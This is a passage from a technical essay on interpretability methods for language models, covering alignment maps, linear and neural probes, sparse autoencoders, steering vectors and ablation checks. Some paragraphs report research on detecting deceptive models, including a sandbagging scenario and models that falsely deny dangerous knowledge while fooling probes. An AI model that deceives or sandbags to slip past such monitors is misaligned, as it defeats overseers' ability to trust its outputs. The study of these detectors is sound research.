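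Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that removing all restrictions on φ makes the method uninformative. Under five assumptions, some alignment map makes any network match any algorithm for the task perfectly, on every interchange between possible inputs. The assumptions are:

- There are at most as many possible inputs as whole numbers, which is true of finite texts.
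- Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and units to match the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly, the map can work like a lookup table. If every input produces a different activation, a complicated enough map can identify the inputs behind any swap, work out what the algorithm would answer, and choose an activation that makes the network give that answer. The network then matches the algorithm because the map computed the answer.

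The assumptions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues proved that transformers, the usual architecture of language models, almost certainly satisfy the second before training if they compute with exact numbers. The third can fail in principle, but in practice language models seem able to produce all their possible outputs.

The experiments went beyond the theorem by using networks that couldn't solve the task. They tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm checks the order of the names and then chooses one. With a non-linear map, which was a neural network with up to eight layers, the match was perfect on test sentences even in models with random weights. A linear map came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained model, and its accuracy rose during training roughly as the model's own accuracy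 did.

A smaller experiment showed that the choice of map can change a conclusion about where a network stores information. The network was given two pairs of objects and had to detect whether the pairs were alike, meaning that both matched or neither did. With linear maps, the results of the two comparisons were easy to find in early layers and much harder to find in the third, which suggested that the network had stopped storing them separately. With non-linear maps, this difference between layers disappeared.

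The theorem proves only that a suitable map exists, not that training will find it or that it will work on new inputs. In one experiment by Sutter and colleagues, the maps never matched an algorithm that stores the first object unchanged, which they attributed to the maps' limited size. More importantly, the non-linear maps scored perfectly on new sentences that reused the training names but failed on sentences with new names. A suitable held-out test can therefore show that a map has memorised its answers, although Sutter and colleagues offer no general rule for how much flexibility to allow.

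One response is to allow only linear maps unless there is evidence for something else. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) partly supports this, noting that nobody had yet found a pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. But researchers have found clearly non-linear representations in small recurrent networks, so the restriction rests on an assumption about language models that could be wrong.

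### Linear maps can also create false matches

Restricting the map to linear functions doesn't remove the problem. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, tried to make a model appear to follow the false grammar rule that a man takes a singular verb and a woman a plural one. They trained alignment maps on Pythia-1B with sentences such as "The man next to the counter is" and "The woman next to the counter are".

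Plain rotations, as in ordinary DAS, had some effect. A slightly more flexible map, which rotates the activations and then applies a linear transformation to just two coordinates, had a strong effect on held-out sentences. It worked by joining two unrelated directions, one that separated men from women and one that changed the verb from singular to plural. Swapping the joined feature made a difference in gender change the verb, although the model doesn't normally connect the two.

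Sutter and colleagues call this a parasite feature. It resembles the halfway direction in the tiny network, but neither of the directions it combines has to be inactive or ignored. A language model uses both gender and number, for example, but neither affects the other. They proved that an invertible linear map can combine any two such directions if the first separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

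The rule about men and women is implausible, but the same thing can happen with a plausible hypothesis. When Llama-3.1-8B adds 27 and 64, it might store a variable for whether to carry a one. If so, replacing that variable's value with the "no carry" value from 18 + 11 should change the answer from 91 to 81. Rotations had failed to find such a variable, but the slightly more flexible map found one that changed the answers as predicted.

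The researchers then examined the plane in which the map made its changes. Sums with and without a carry differed along one direction, while the answer changed along a perpendicular one. By contrast, when they used the same kind of map for subject-verb agreement, which the model does compute, singular and plural sentences already lay in the regions that produced singular and plural verbs.

Removing the whole plane from Llama's activations lowered its accuracy on two-digit sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random planes left it at 99.1% on average. This shows that a feature can control the answer in an interchange even though the model can add almost perfectly without it. The small drop doesn't prove that Llama never uses the plane, because a model can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

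## When is the more general method the better one?

A method that is too narrow for a concept has a bias that no amount of data removes. Suppose two classes have the same average activation, but one has three times the spread of the other. With unlimited data, the difference of means is zero, and if both classes are normally distributed, every weighted sum has an AUROC of 0.5. A score based on distance from the average, which a small neural network can compute, has an AUROC of 0.80 even in one dimension.

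Flexible methods should work better when a concept has a shape that one direction can't capture and the researcher has enough data to learn that shape. Researchers disagree about how often concepts in language models have such a shape.

### Neural-network probes with a million examples

In *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, Bhandari, Harshith M R and colleagues (2026) found a clear advantage for neural networks. They asked three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and trained probes to detect whether a model's own answer was correct.

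Correct answers can differ from wrong ones in length or phrasing, so the researchers designed labels that length or phrasing alone can't predict. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer. The label is 1 if the word fits, as when "False" follows a wrong answer, and 0 if it doesn't. All four combinations of answer (correct or wrong) and word appear equally often, so a long answer is as likely to have the label 1 as the label 0.

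Sampling 32 answers to each of 20,000 questions and keeping the distinct ones gave 643,000 training examples for Gemma-2-2b and 1.22 million each for Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B. On new TriviaQA questions, a neural network with three hidden layers beat linear discriminant analysis, the best of the linear methods, by 0.05 to 0.10 AUROC. The scores were 0.759 against 0.711 for Gemma, 0.687 against 0.610 for Llama and 0.732 against 0.632 for Qwen.

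The researchers then applied the same probes, without retraining, to HaluEval and to PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things. A dash marks a score they could not distinguish from chance.

| Model and test set | Neural network | Logistic regression | Linear discriminant analysis | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HaluEval | 0.745 | 0.667 | 0.703 | 0.616 |
| Gemma, PopQA | 0.653 | – | 0.558 | – |
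| Llama, HaluEval | 0.710 | 0.633 | 0.630 | 0.597 |
| Llama, PopQA | 0.678 | 0.649 | 0.661 | 0.589 |
| Qwen, HaluEval | 0.678 | 0.612 | 0.643 | 0.671 |
| Qwen, PopQA | 0.573 | 0.591 | 0.595 | 0.672 |

The neural network led in five of the six tests. The exception was Qwen on PopQA, where the difference of means led by 0.67 to 0.57, although it had scored only 0.54 on the TriviaQA validation questions. PopQA results are harder to interpret because the models' replies were often requests to clarify which person or thing a question referred to, and the automatic matching counted those replies as wrong.

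Lee, Seo and Lim attributed most of the apparent advantage of complicated hallucination detectors to the difficulty of estimating covariance. Bhandari and colleagues checked whether that could explain their own result. Fitting linear discriminant analysis to all the data instead of 20,000 examples raised its AUROC by 0.054 in Llama and 0.033 in Qwen, which closed 41% and 25% of the gap to the neural network. The full data had 280 to 600 examples per dimension, and Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage formula gave the simple target less than 0.01% of the weight. Choosing the amount of shrinkage on validation data changed the test scores by at most 0.01. So the rest of the gap doesn't come from a badly estimated covariance.

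It could come from the labels. We can write a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as −1, and "True" as 1 and "False" as −1. If a model stored these two numbers as separate coordinates, the examples where the word fits the answer (label 1) would lie at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and those where it doesn't (label 0) would lie at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both pairs average (0, 0), and no straight line separates them, as with the striped and unstriped animals earlier. A linear probe can therefore succeed only if the model already computes whether the word fits the answer, while a neural network probe can compute this from the two coordinates.

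A neural network probe can also exploit a confound by combining it with another feature. Suppose that 70% of correct answers are short and 70% of wrong answers are long. Length alone doesn't predict the label, as the researchers intended, but a probe that pairs "short" with "True" and "long" with "False" is right 70% of the time. The balanced labels therefore protect a linear probe, but not a neural network, from confounds of this kind.

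Bhandari and colleagues leave open whether their neural networks combined features in this way. The successful transfer is some evidence that the networks didn't rely on a shortcut specific to TriviaQA, though answer length might be related to correctness in all three datasets. When the researchers applied the probes to TriviaQA answers with no word added, the neural network still scored 0.703 in Gemma but did no better than chance in Llama and Qwen, so what it had learned in those two models depended on the added word.

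To find out why the neural network does better, the researchers could fit one linear probe to the examples ending in "True" and another to those ending in "False", since they know which word they added. If the two probes together matched the neural network, the network's advantage would come from combining the word with the answer, and not from a curved representation of correctness.

The balanced labels may themselves have helped. Neural networks trained on ordinary correct-or-wrong labels did better than those trained on balanced labels on new TriviaQA questions in Gemma and Llama, but worse in five of the six transfer tests. In Gemma, for example, the ordinary labels gave 0.654 on HaluEval and the balanced ones 0.745. The two sets of probes also read different tokens, so the labels may not explain the whole difference.

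### Why other studies find smaller gains

*Anticipating Errors Before Generation* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks on two datasets, one about misconceptions and one about concepts. Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026), in *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, make the same comparison for answers to medical exam questions. The table shows these results alongside those on hallucinations and factual correctness. Gains are in AUROC except for *Anticipating Errors*, which uses F1 averaged over the classes.

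| Study | Examples | Neural network minus linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| *Anticipating Errors*, misconceptions | 565 | −0.024 to +0.012 |
| Mishra and colleagues | 800 | +0.037 on average |
| Lee, Seo and Lim | 4,135 to 20,000 | within 0.002 |
| *Anticipating Errors*, concepts | 15,384 | +0.007 to +0.032 |
| Bhandari and colleagues | 643,000 to 1.22 million | +0.05 to +0.10 |

Sample size explains part of the pattern. In *Anticipating Errors*, the neural network did worse in 11 of 12 comparisons on the dataset with 565 examples and better in all 12 on the one with 15,384, although the datasets also differ in what their labels mean. But Lee, Seo and Lim found no gain with about as many examples as the larger dataset, while Mishra and colleagues found an average gain of 0.037 with only 800. Mishra and colleagues don't consider their gain meaningful because the confidence intervals overlapped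 in 15 of 16 comparisons, but overlapping intervals don't show that two methods are equal. Their gain is also not far below the smallest gap that Bhandari and colleagues report.

The largest samples are also less varied than their size suggests. A million examples from 20,000 questions means 32 to 61 examples per question, many of them similar answers.

The labels probably matter more. The difference of means had an average AUROC of 0.834 in Lee, Seo and Lim's experiments, where the labels simply marked hallucinations. With the balanced labels, it scored only 0.54 to 0.66 on validation data. Balancing removes much of what a class average can detect, which leaves more room for a neural network to improve on it.

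The tasks also differ, because Bhandari and colleagues used each model's own answers, while Lee, Seo and Lim limit their conclusions to supplied answers. Lee, Seo and Lim suggest that this difference explains why another group found neural networks better at detecting hallucinations in free-form text. Model size may also matter, since some researchers have found that a straight cut separates true from false more easily in larger models, and Bhandari and colleagues tested only small ones. No study has varied these factors one at a time.

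### Concepts that need several directions

Capturing a concept can take more than one direction without requiring a neural network. In 2024, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler sought to explain why probes trained on affirmative statements often fail on negated ones. They proposed that truth occupies a two-dimensional subspace, with one direction for truth and another for polarity (whether a statement is affirmative or negated).

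This could happen if, for example, being true changes the activation by (1, 2) in an affirmative statement and by (1, −2) in a negated one. Training on affirmative statements alone gives the direction (1, 2), before scaling. On that direction, being true changes a negated statement's score by 1 × 1 − 2 × 2 = −3, so true negated statements score below false ones. Poulis and colleagues saw such a reversal in the early layers of Llama. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, the difference of means is (1, 0), which scores true statements of both kinds higher than false ones. The second dimension explains the failure, but more varied contrast data can fix it without a more flexible method.

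Later tests have given little support to the two-dimensional subspace. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tried using it to detect lies by a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. They trained several kinds of probe with 1,000 examples from a collection of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, and tested them on four other kinds of lie. Averaged over these tests and two layers, the two-dimensional probe had an AUROC of 0.48, compared with 0.47 for logistic regression, 0.42 for a probe with quadratic terms and 0.41 for the difference of means. All four averages are below the 0.5 expected from guessing, and the researchers ran no significance tests, so the ranking is little evidence that one method is better than another.

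Lee, Seo and Lim also tried a probe restricted to two dimensions, which scored 0.910, compared with 0.954 for averaged probes that used every dimension. However, they trained and tested within each dataset, so they didn't test transfer to new kinds of statement, which the two-dimensional subspace was meant to help with.

Transfer may need many more than two dimensions. Bhandari and colleagues projected Gemma's activations onto the directions that explain most of their variation, and retrained the neural network on the projections alone. The table shows how much of its above-chance AUROC remained.

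| Directions kept, out of 2,304 | TriviaQA | HaluEval | PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 94% | 97% | 102% |
| 64 | 85% | 95% | 56% |
| 16 | 72% | 75% | no better than chance |

A researcher who looked only at TriviaQA might have kept 64 directions and lost almost half of the performance on PopQA. Truth could still have a low-dimensional representation, because the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that encode it. For example, a two-dimensional plane that encodes truth could be spread over hundreds of these directions.

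Days of the week are a clearer case for using more than one direction. Language models represent them in a circle. If the seven days are equally spaced, moving forward two days means rotating by two sevenths of the circle, or about 103 degrees. The vector from Monday to Wednesday points in a different direction from the vector from Thursday to Saturday, and the seven such vectors add up to zero. The difference of means between every day and the day two days later is therefore zero, with any amount of data. No fixed steering vector can represent "two days later", but rotating the activation within the plane of the circle works for every day.

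Two linear probes, one for each coordinate of the circle, are enough to identify the day, so a neural network is unnecessary. When researchers know the shape of a concept, they can add only the flexibility it requires and keep the number of parameters small.

### Sparse autoencoders

The difference of means gives one direction for a concept that the researcher already has in mind. A sparse autoencoder learns thousands of directions at once from unlabelled activations. It turns an activation h into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

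z = σ(Wh + b), ĥ = Dz + c

The function σ sets small values to zero. Training adjusts W, D, b and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (number of non-zero entries in z)

Each entry of z is called a feature, and the matching column of D is the direction the feature adds to the activation. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept. To label a feature, researchers usually show a language model texts that strongly activate the feature and ask for a description.

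In *AXBENCH*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared such features with simpler methods in two Gemma models, at two layers of each. They took 500 concepts per layer from the existing feature descriptions. The methods that need labels were trained on 144 texts per concept, half of which contained the concept. To test steering, they had the models answer ordinary instructions, and another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The combined score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, which is zero if any rating is zero.

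| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Autoencoder feature with the matching description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Logistic regression on word counts | 0.914 | not applicable |
| Asking a language model | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Here the difference of means beat the autoencoder features at both detection and steering, though prompting the model to include the concept steered it far better than either. Much of the autoencoders' weakness in detection came from the descriptions of their features. Choosing the feature that best separated the training texts, instead of the one with the matching description, raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but did not improve steering.

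The detection test was also fairly easy. Counting words, without looking inside the model, gave an AUROC of 0.914. In the training data, GPT-4o mini wrote the texts with the concept and Gemma wrote those without it, so the two sets also differed in author. The test therefore shows that simple methods do well on concepts with a distinctive vocabulary, but it is weaker evidence about subtler ones.

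Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used 113 datasets, including some they expected to be difficult, such as one on whether a headline had appeared on a front page. They began with five methods: logistic regression, logistic regression on principal components, nearest neighbours, boosted decision trees and a neural network. For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score and recorded its test score. They then repeated this with autoencoder probes added to the candidates. These probes apply logistic regression to the 16 or 128 autoencoder features whose averages differ most between the classes.

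Adding autoencoder probes to the list of candidates could only raise the best validation score or leave it unchanged, but the average test score fell slightly. The procedure chose an autoencoder probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and sometimes a good validation score was just luck. Kantamneni and colleagues had hoped that autoencoders would help when data were poor, so they also tried training sets as small as two examples and classes as unequal as 5% and 95%. Adding the autoencoder probes brought no average gain there either. In a separate comparison with up to half the training labels corrupted, an autoencoder probe did no better than logistic regression.

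Jørgensen and Hansen (May 2026) describe their paper, *Steering LLMs?*, as a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They kept its scoring method but found features and concepts differently. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where users tag posts with topics such as baseball. For each tag, they looked for features that were active in posts with the tag and inactive in others. They discarded rare tags, as well as features with little estimated effect on the model's output, and kept the 50 best matches for each site.

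These features steered much better. On several sites, they scored close to LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, which scored about 0.6 on AxBench in the larger Gemma model. The difference of means scored much lower on AxBench in the same model, at 0.322 and 0.158. One feature, for alcohol, led the model to translate "good evening" into French correctly and then add a warning about drinking too much.

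This reverses AxBench's ranking only if scores on different concepts are comparable, and they probably aren't. Jørgensen and Hansen didn't run the difference of means on their new concepts. Prompting also scored higher on the new concepts than on the old ones, which suggests that simple tags are easier to work with than AxBench's descriptions. And keeping the 50 best matches favours concepts for which the autoencoder happens to have a good feature. The newer experiment tests whether some of the autoencoder's features steer well, whereas AxBench measures how well a method can steer towards a concept chosen in advance.

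Better feature selection seems to account for part of the improvement. The selected features steered better than random ones even with their original descriptions. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a steering strength for each feature. They believed AxBench had used one strength for all features, but Wu and colleagues describe choosing a strength separately for every concept. The new method didn't work well in Llama-3.1-8B, and prompting still worked better in Gemma.

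Autoencoders can suggest concepts that nobody thought to label, an advantage that neither benchmark measures. When researchers can already give examples of a concept, the evidence still favours simpler methods.

### When the new data are different

Mishra and colleagues separated several ways new medical text can differ from a probe's training data. They took 500 questions from MedQA, a set based on US medical licensing exams, and paired each with a correct and a wrong answer. They had a language model rewrite every pair in four styles: textbook prose, a patient's plain language, a doctor's abbreviated notes and casual internet writing. They then trained probes on the textbook versions of 400 questions, using four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters.

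The table gives average AUROCs. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it shows roughly how unusual each style is.

| Style | Perplexity | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | 8.6 | 0.776 | 0.754 |
| Patient | 13.1 | 0.737 | 0.723 |
| Casual | 51.6 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| Clinical notes | 62.0 | 0.673 | 0.731 |

Logistic regression was slightly better in three styles, and the difference of means was clearly better on clinical notes, the style furthest from the training data. Over all four styles, the two methods scored about the same, at 0.721 and 0.724. The scores for the three rewritten styles include questions whose textbook versions were in the probes' training data. On unseen questions alone, the difference of means had a larger advantage on clinical notes, 0.070, and had it in all four models.

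A stronger penalty moves logistic regression towards the difference of means, so if the difference of means transfers better, the penalty was probably too weak. Mishra and colleagues suggest that the penalty tied the probe too closely to textbook prose, but it more likely loosened that tie. Trying several penalties would test whether a stronger one improves transfer.

Training a probe on a mixture of the four styles also helped. The probe gained 0.061 on average in the three styles other than textbook prose and lost at most 0.033 on textbook prose.

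Changing the source of the questions had a much larger effect than either of these. The textbook probe's score fell by 0.21, to 0.561, on MedMCQA, a set of Indian medical entrance exam questions. Rewriting 100 of these questions in the style of MedQA, with the answers unchanged, made no difference. When the language model rewrote the answers too, the score rose to 0.727. So the probe may have partly learned how that language model writes correct and wrong answers, and choosing between two linear methods would not fix that.

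Restricting a probe can greatly improve transfer if the restriction keeps the right directions. In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained probes on role-playing scenarios in which Llama-3.1-8B was honest or deceptive. A probe on the full activations had an AUROC of 0.706 on a scenario about reporting insider trading and 0.606 on sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Probes trained on the same role-playing scenarios but restricted to about 15 principal components reached 0.929 and 0.832. Probes restricted to the same number of components, chosen for having the highest variance, did much worse.

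Those scores are an upper limit, because the researchers used labelled examples from the new scenarios to choose the components. They also asked a language model to describe each component and judge whether it would apply elsewhere. The 19 components it rated highest gave scores of 0.881 and 0.662 without any labels from the new scenarios. In the single model tested, this approach recovered most of the possible gain in one scenario and a quarter of it in the other.

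Autoencoder features have not solved the problem, although in principle they should separate general concepts from incidental ones. Kantamneni and colleagues tested these features on eight datasets with changes such as a new language or altered names, and the features often transferred worse than logistic regression. Removing features that seemed irrelevant raised AUROC by 0.024 on one dataset and 0.052 on another.

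Sometimes every method fails. Moustafa and colleagues tested probes on models that falsely denied knowing how to do something dangerous. Logistic regression, the quadratic probe, the two-dimensional probe and the difference of means all had AUROCs between 0.12 and 0.19, which means they usually rated the lies as more honest than the truthful replies. Probes that were trained on part of the same dataset and read the activations after a follow-up question scored about 0.95. The activations contained the information needed to detect the lies, but the lies used to train the first four probes led them to rank the replies backwards.

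### Conditions that favour flexibility

A more flexible method is most likely to help when a simpler one has stopped improving with more data. For linear discriminant analysis, one sign of this is a Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage weight near zero, which means that the covariance is no longer hard to estimate. If a neural network still does better on new examples, the linear method's remaining error is probably bias. A flexible probe needs many varied examples, and labels that rule out both single confounds and combinations of them, since it can use either.

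A wider search can also work better when its training objective matches the intended use. In AxBench, the method ReFT-r1 learns a single direction, like the difference of means, but trains it both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the example texts. From the same 144 examples, ReFT-r1 detected concepts about as well as the difference of means (0.938 against 0.942) and scored more than twice as high on steering (0.543 against 0.239). A vector trained only to make the texts more likely scored 0.026 on steering, so training on the output was not enough by itself.

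Wu and colleagues designed both ReFT-r1 and the benchmark, but they measured steering on instructions they had not used to choose the steering strength. Their results are therefore fair evidence for someone who wants to change what a model writes. The results don't show that the model normally uses the direction to represent the concept, for the same reasons that a large effect from distributed alignment search doesn't.

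## How should one choose among methods?

A researcher can choose between methods by comparing them on data not used to fit or tune them. The comparison is informative only if the data and measurements resemble the eventual use and the researcher decides before seeing the scores what result would make one method better. Each method should first pass two quick checks. Directions computed from two halves of the data should agree, and the method should score about 0.5 on held-out data when the researcher shuffles the labels.

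### Fix the use first

The best method can depend on the use, even within one model. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compares the difference of means with logistic regression for finding directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The directions were for deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (here, agreeing with a user's false belief). For deception and high-stakes situations, logistic regression was best at detecting the behaviour in new kinds of text and the difference of means was best at steering on the paper's main measure, but for sycophancy the results were reversed.

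Part of the reversal probably comes from the choice of tokens. The sycophantic and candid replies followed the same template and differed mainly in the last words, so averaging over all tokens diluted the signal. The best detector of sycophancy was a difference of means taken at the last token, but Bajwa and Poesio never steered with it. The best method for steering was a logistic regression probe that had learned which tokens to weight most heavily.

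The best layer also depended on whether the goal was detection or steering. For deception, detection worked best at layer 12 of 32 and steering at layers 11–15. Steering worked best at layers 6–10 for both high-stakes situations and sycophancy, while detection worked best at layers 20 and 19, respectively. A layer chosen for detecting high-stakes situations would therefore be at least ten layers too late for steering.

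Even "changing the model" is too vague a goal. Bajwa and Poesio measured steering in two ways. They steered the model's activations on a finished conversation and asked it whether the assistant in the conversation had shown a given behaviour. They also steered the model while it wrote a reply, which another language model graded from 1 to 10 for the behaviour. On new kinds of text about deception and high-stakes situations, steering shifted the model's judgement of the conversation but hardly changed its replies. For sycophancy, steering with the difference of means at a moderate strength made the model less likely to call a conversation sycophantic, but raised the sycophancy grade of its own replies from about 1 to more than 9 and made them much less coherent. Anyone who wants to change a model's replies therefore has to measure the replies themselves, including their quality.

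### Hold out whole topics and datasets

A random split tests a method on more of the same kind of text, so a high score does not show that the method will work on other kinds. Bajwa and Poesio trained five deception probes on pairs in which the assistant states the same fact and only the system prompt changes, describing the assistant as honest or deceptive. On held-out facts, three of the probes had an AUROC of 1.000. Bajwa and Poesio then tested the probes on two other datasets. In one, the system prompt was again the only difference between honest and deceptive examples, and four probes scored above 0.95. In the other, the replies themselves differed, and no probe scored above 0.706.

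A split can also leak information when related examples land in both the training and test data. In an earlier analysis for *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Jan Kirin built several rows of data from each source item and then split the rows at random. Close relatives of the test rows ended up in the training data and inflated the scores. Splitting by item solves this problem, and the same applies to any group of related texts. If 20 statements share a template, all 20 belong on the same side of the split. The confidence interval should also come from resampling the groups, because 20 statements from one template give less information than 20 unrelated ones.

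How much to hold out depends on how far the eventual use is from the training data. If a monitor will run on real conversations, at least one test set, even a small one, should contain them. If the researcher has only one dataset, holding out whole topics and templates is the next best choice.

### Choose settings on one split and report on another

Every setting a researcher can tune, including the layer, the token, the steering strength and any penalty, is another chance to pick a lucky result. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) keeps this luck out of the final score when comparing steering vectors computed from different tokens. For each vector, it uses validation questions to choose the layer to read, the layer to steer and the strength, then measures success on separate test questions. It repeats this over five random splits. Vectors from the last token of the prompt beat vectors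 averaged over the answer's tokens by 0.20 in Llama, 0.29 in Qwen and 0.28 in Gemma. Both kinds of vector went through the same tuning, so the gain doesn't come from giving one of them more attempts.

A score that training has directly increased is weaker evidence still. Kirin studied a looped language model, which runs the same layers several times for each token. His model, Ouro-RLTT, has 2.6 billion parameters and runs its 48 layers four times. Probes could partly predict whether an answer would be correct, so he tried to make correct answers more common by steering. He chose the direction in seven ways:

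- the probe's weights
- the difference of means between successful and unsuccessful answers
- the probe's direction with its size adjusted to the activations
- the gradient of a probe's score
- a small trained network, or adapter, derived from a classifier
- an adapter trained to make the correct answer more probable when the model reads a supplied text
- an adapter trained with reinforcement learning to earn a reward for its answers

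None of the seven methods consistently helped. The last adapter earned more reward during training, as intended. But on 12 held-out tasks with four answers each, it succeeded 23 times out of 48, compared with 22 for a random direction and 21 for no steering. The sixth method failed in a similar way. It raised the probability of the correct answer in supplied text but had no effect when the model wrote freely.

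The tests were small and the steering was weak, so the results don't rule out a modest benefit or show that stronger steering would fail. They do show why a training reward can't replace a held-out test, since Kirin could have reported a success based on the reward alone.

### Compare interventions on equal terms

Researchers should compare steering directions at the same level of side effects, as Sadeghi and Becker did, so that no direction ranks higher just because it disturbs the model more.

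No single measure covers every side effect. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses eleven, including fluency, relevance to the instruction, accuracy on exam questions and social bias. A practical compromise is to set the steering strength with one measure and check the others at that strength.

A steering vector can also appear to improve a model because of the questions in the test. If the vector makes the model answer "no" more often, it will correct many mistakes on questions whose answer is "no". *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026) recommends applying the vector to tasks on which the model already scores at least 95%. If accuracy collapses there, the vector has pushed the model towards one answer without improving its reasoning. The paper also recommends comparing the vector with a baseline that adds a constant to the score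 of the favoured answer.

Steering with a random direction shows how much of an effect comes from disturbing the model at all. When Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards answering "I don't know", some wrong answers became correct. Among questions the model could sometimes answer, this happened for 11% in Llama, 3% in Qwen and 3% in Gemma. A random direction with the same side effect corrected 6%, 6% and 9%, so these corrections are not good evidence that steering helps a model recall facts. But their steering increased "I don't know" replies far more than a random direction did. Among wrong answers that the models rarely repeated, the increase was the 18 to 44 percentage points mentioned earlier, compared with 1 to 9 for the random direction.

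A random direction can have a sizeable effect. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), one random direction lowered the measured outcome by 6.6 and 7.8 percentage points at two high strengths. Using many random directions is better than using one, because a single direction may happen to be unusually harmful or harmless.

Training can inflate the effect of a learned direction in an interchange intervention, so researchers can also compare it with the effect of copying the whole activation at the same place. Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the whole-activation effect with its interval, then reporting the learned effect as a multiple of the whole-activation effect. If copying the whole activation has no clear effect but the learned direction does, they advise against concluding that the model uses that place.

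In one example, a small Qwen model processes a film review containing the words "sweet" and "cherished". At "sweet" in layer 8, a direction trained with distributed alignment search has 0.97 times the effect of the whole activation. At "cherished" in layer 10, it has 8.5 times the effect, and holding the model's attention weights fixed removes 89% of that effect. The check takes at most five extra runs of the model per test pair and no training, so compute is rarely a reason to skip it.

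### Add the direction, then remove it

Steering shows that pushing along a direction can change a behaviour, but not that the behaviour normally depends on that direction. Ablation comes closer to testing that dependence, and researchers sometimes call it a necessity check.

The best method can differ between detection, steering and removal. In a Gemma 2 model, the difference-of-means direction detected and steered refusals, but removing it made refusals slightly more common, while removing the direction given by a logistic regression probe's weights made them less common. For sycophancy in a Llama 3 model, removing the difference-of-means direction worked and removing the probe's direction had no effect. So neither method is a safe default for removal.

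A confound can cause such a failure. In the earlier example with long and short statements, ablating the difference of means would remove a mixture of truth and length. Among statements of the same length, the AUROC for truth would fall only from 0.92 to 0.86, so a model could still use most of the information about truth.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found a more general problem with the check. He trained small networks on tasks such as tracking whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones. He then trained a probe to read the answer from the activations, ablated the probe's direction, and trained a new probe on what remained. In 58 of 60 runs, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the first probe's.

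Suppose a network stores the same value y twice, as (y, y), and a probe reads the first copy. Ablating that copy leaves (0, y), and a new probe can still read y from the second. If the network was using the first copy, its performance collapses even though y is still there. If it was using the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it may depend on y completely. So neither a large drop in performance nor the absence of one shows whether the network needs y.

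Jiang's remedy is to keep removing directions and refitting until no linear probe does better than guessing, then compare the loss of accuracy with that from removing the same number of random directions. On the odd-or-even task, a Pythia model lost 71% of its above-chance accuracy and a Mamba model lost 89%, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random directions. Removing a single direction from these models had reduced their accuracy only slightly. In most of the pretrained models' runs, some information was still readable when Jiang stopped, so complete removal might have reduced accuracy further. In one run of a smaller network, however, he removed all the linearly readable information and the network still solved the task.

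By contrast, ablating the difference of means for a concept with two values leaves little for a refitted linear probe to find, as in Lee, Seo and Lim's experiment, but the concept may still be present. In the example with long and short statements, a probe refitted after the ablation would have an AUROC of about 0.53 on all the statements together, but 0.86 among statements of equal length. The refitted probe therefore needs test data balanced for any suspected confound.

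### Set a margin in advance

When held-out scores are close, the simpler method is usually the better choice. It has fewer settings to get wrong, needs less data and is easier to recompute when the model changes. Researchers should decide what counts as close before they see the results.

Many people use the one-standard-error rule to choose settings within one method. scikit-learn's *Balance model complexity and cross-validated score* describes it as choosing the simplest model whose performance is within one standard error of the best. The standard error measures how much an average score typically varies from sample to sample. Researchers often estimate it by dividing the standard deviation of the cross-validation scores by the square root of the number of folds.

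Suppose a researcher tunes the discriminant direction with five folds and gets these invented results, where τ is again the average within-class variance.

| λ | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| τ | 0.950 |
| 3τ | 0.946 |
| 10τ | 0.942 |
| 30τ | 0.921 |

If the scores behind the best result have a standard deviation of 0.022, the standard error is 0.022/√5, or about 0.01. The rule accepts any λ with a score of at least 0.940 and picks the simplest, 10τ, which is closest to the difference of means. The advantage of λ = τ is small enough to be luck, and a larger λ relies less on the estimated covariance.

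The one standard error rule is a convention, with no guarantee that it works well. Chen and Yang (2021), in *The One Standard Error Rule for Model Selection*, question whether it works as well as its popularity suggests. One weakness is that the usual formula can underestimate the standard error, because it treats the folds as independent although their training sets overlap.

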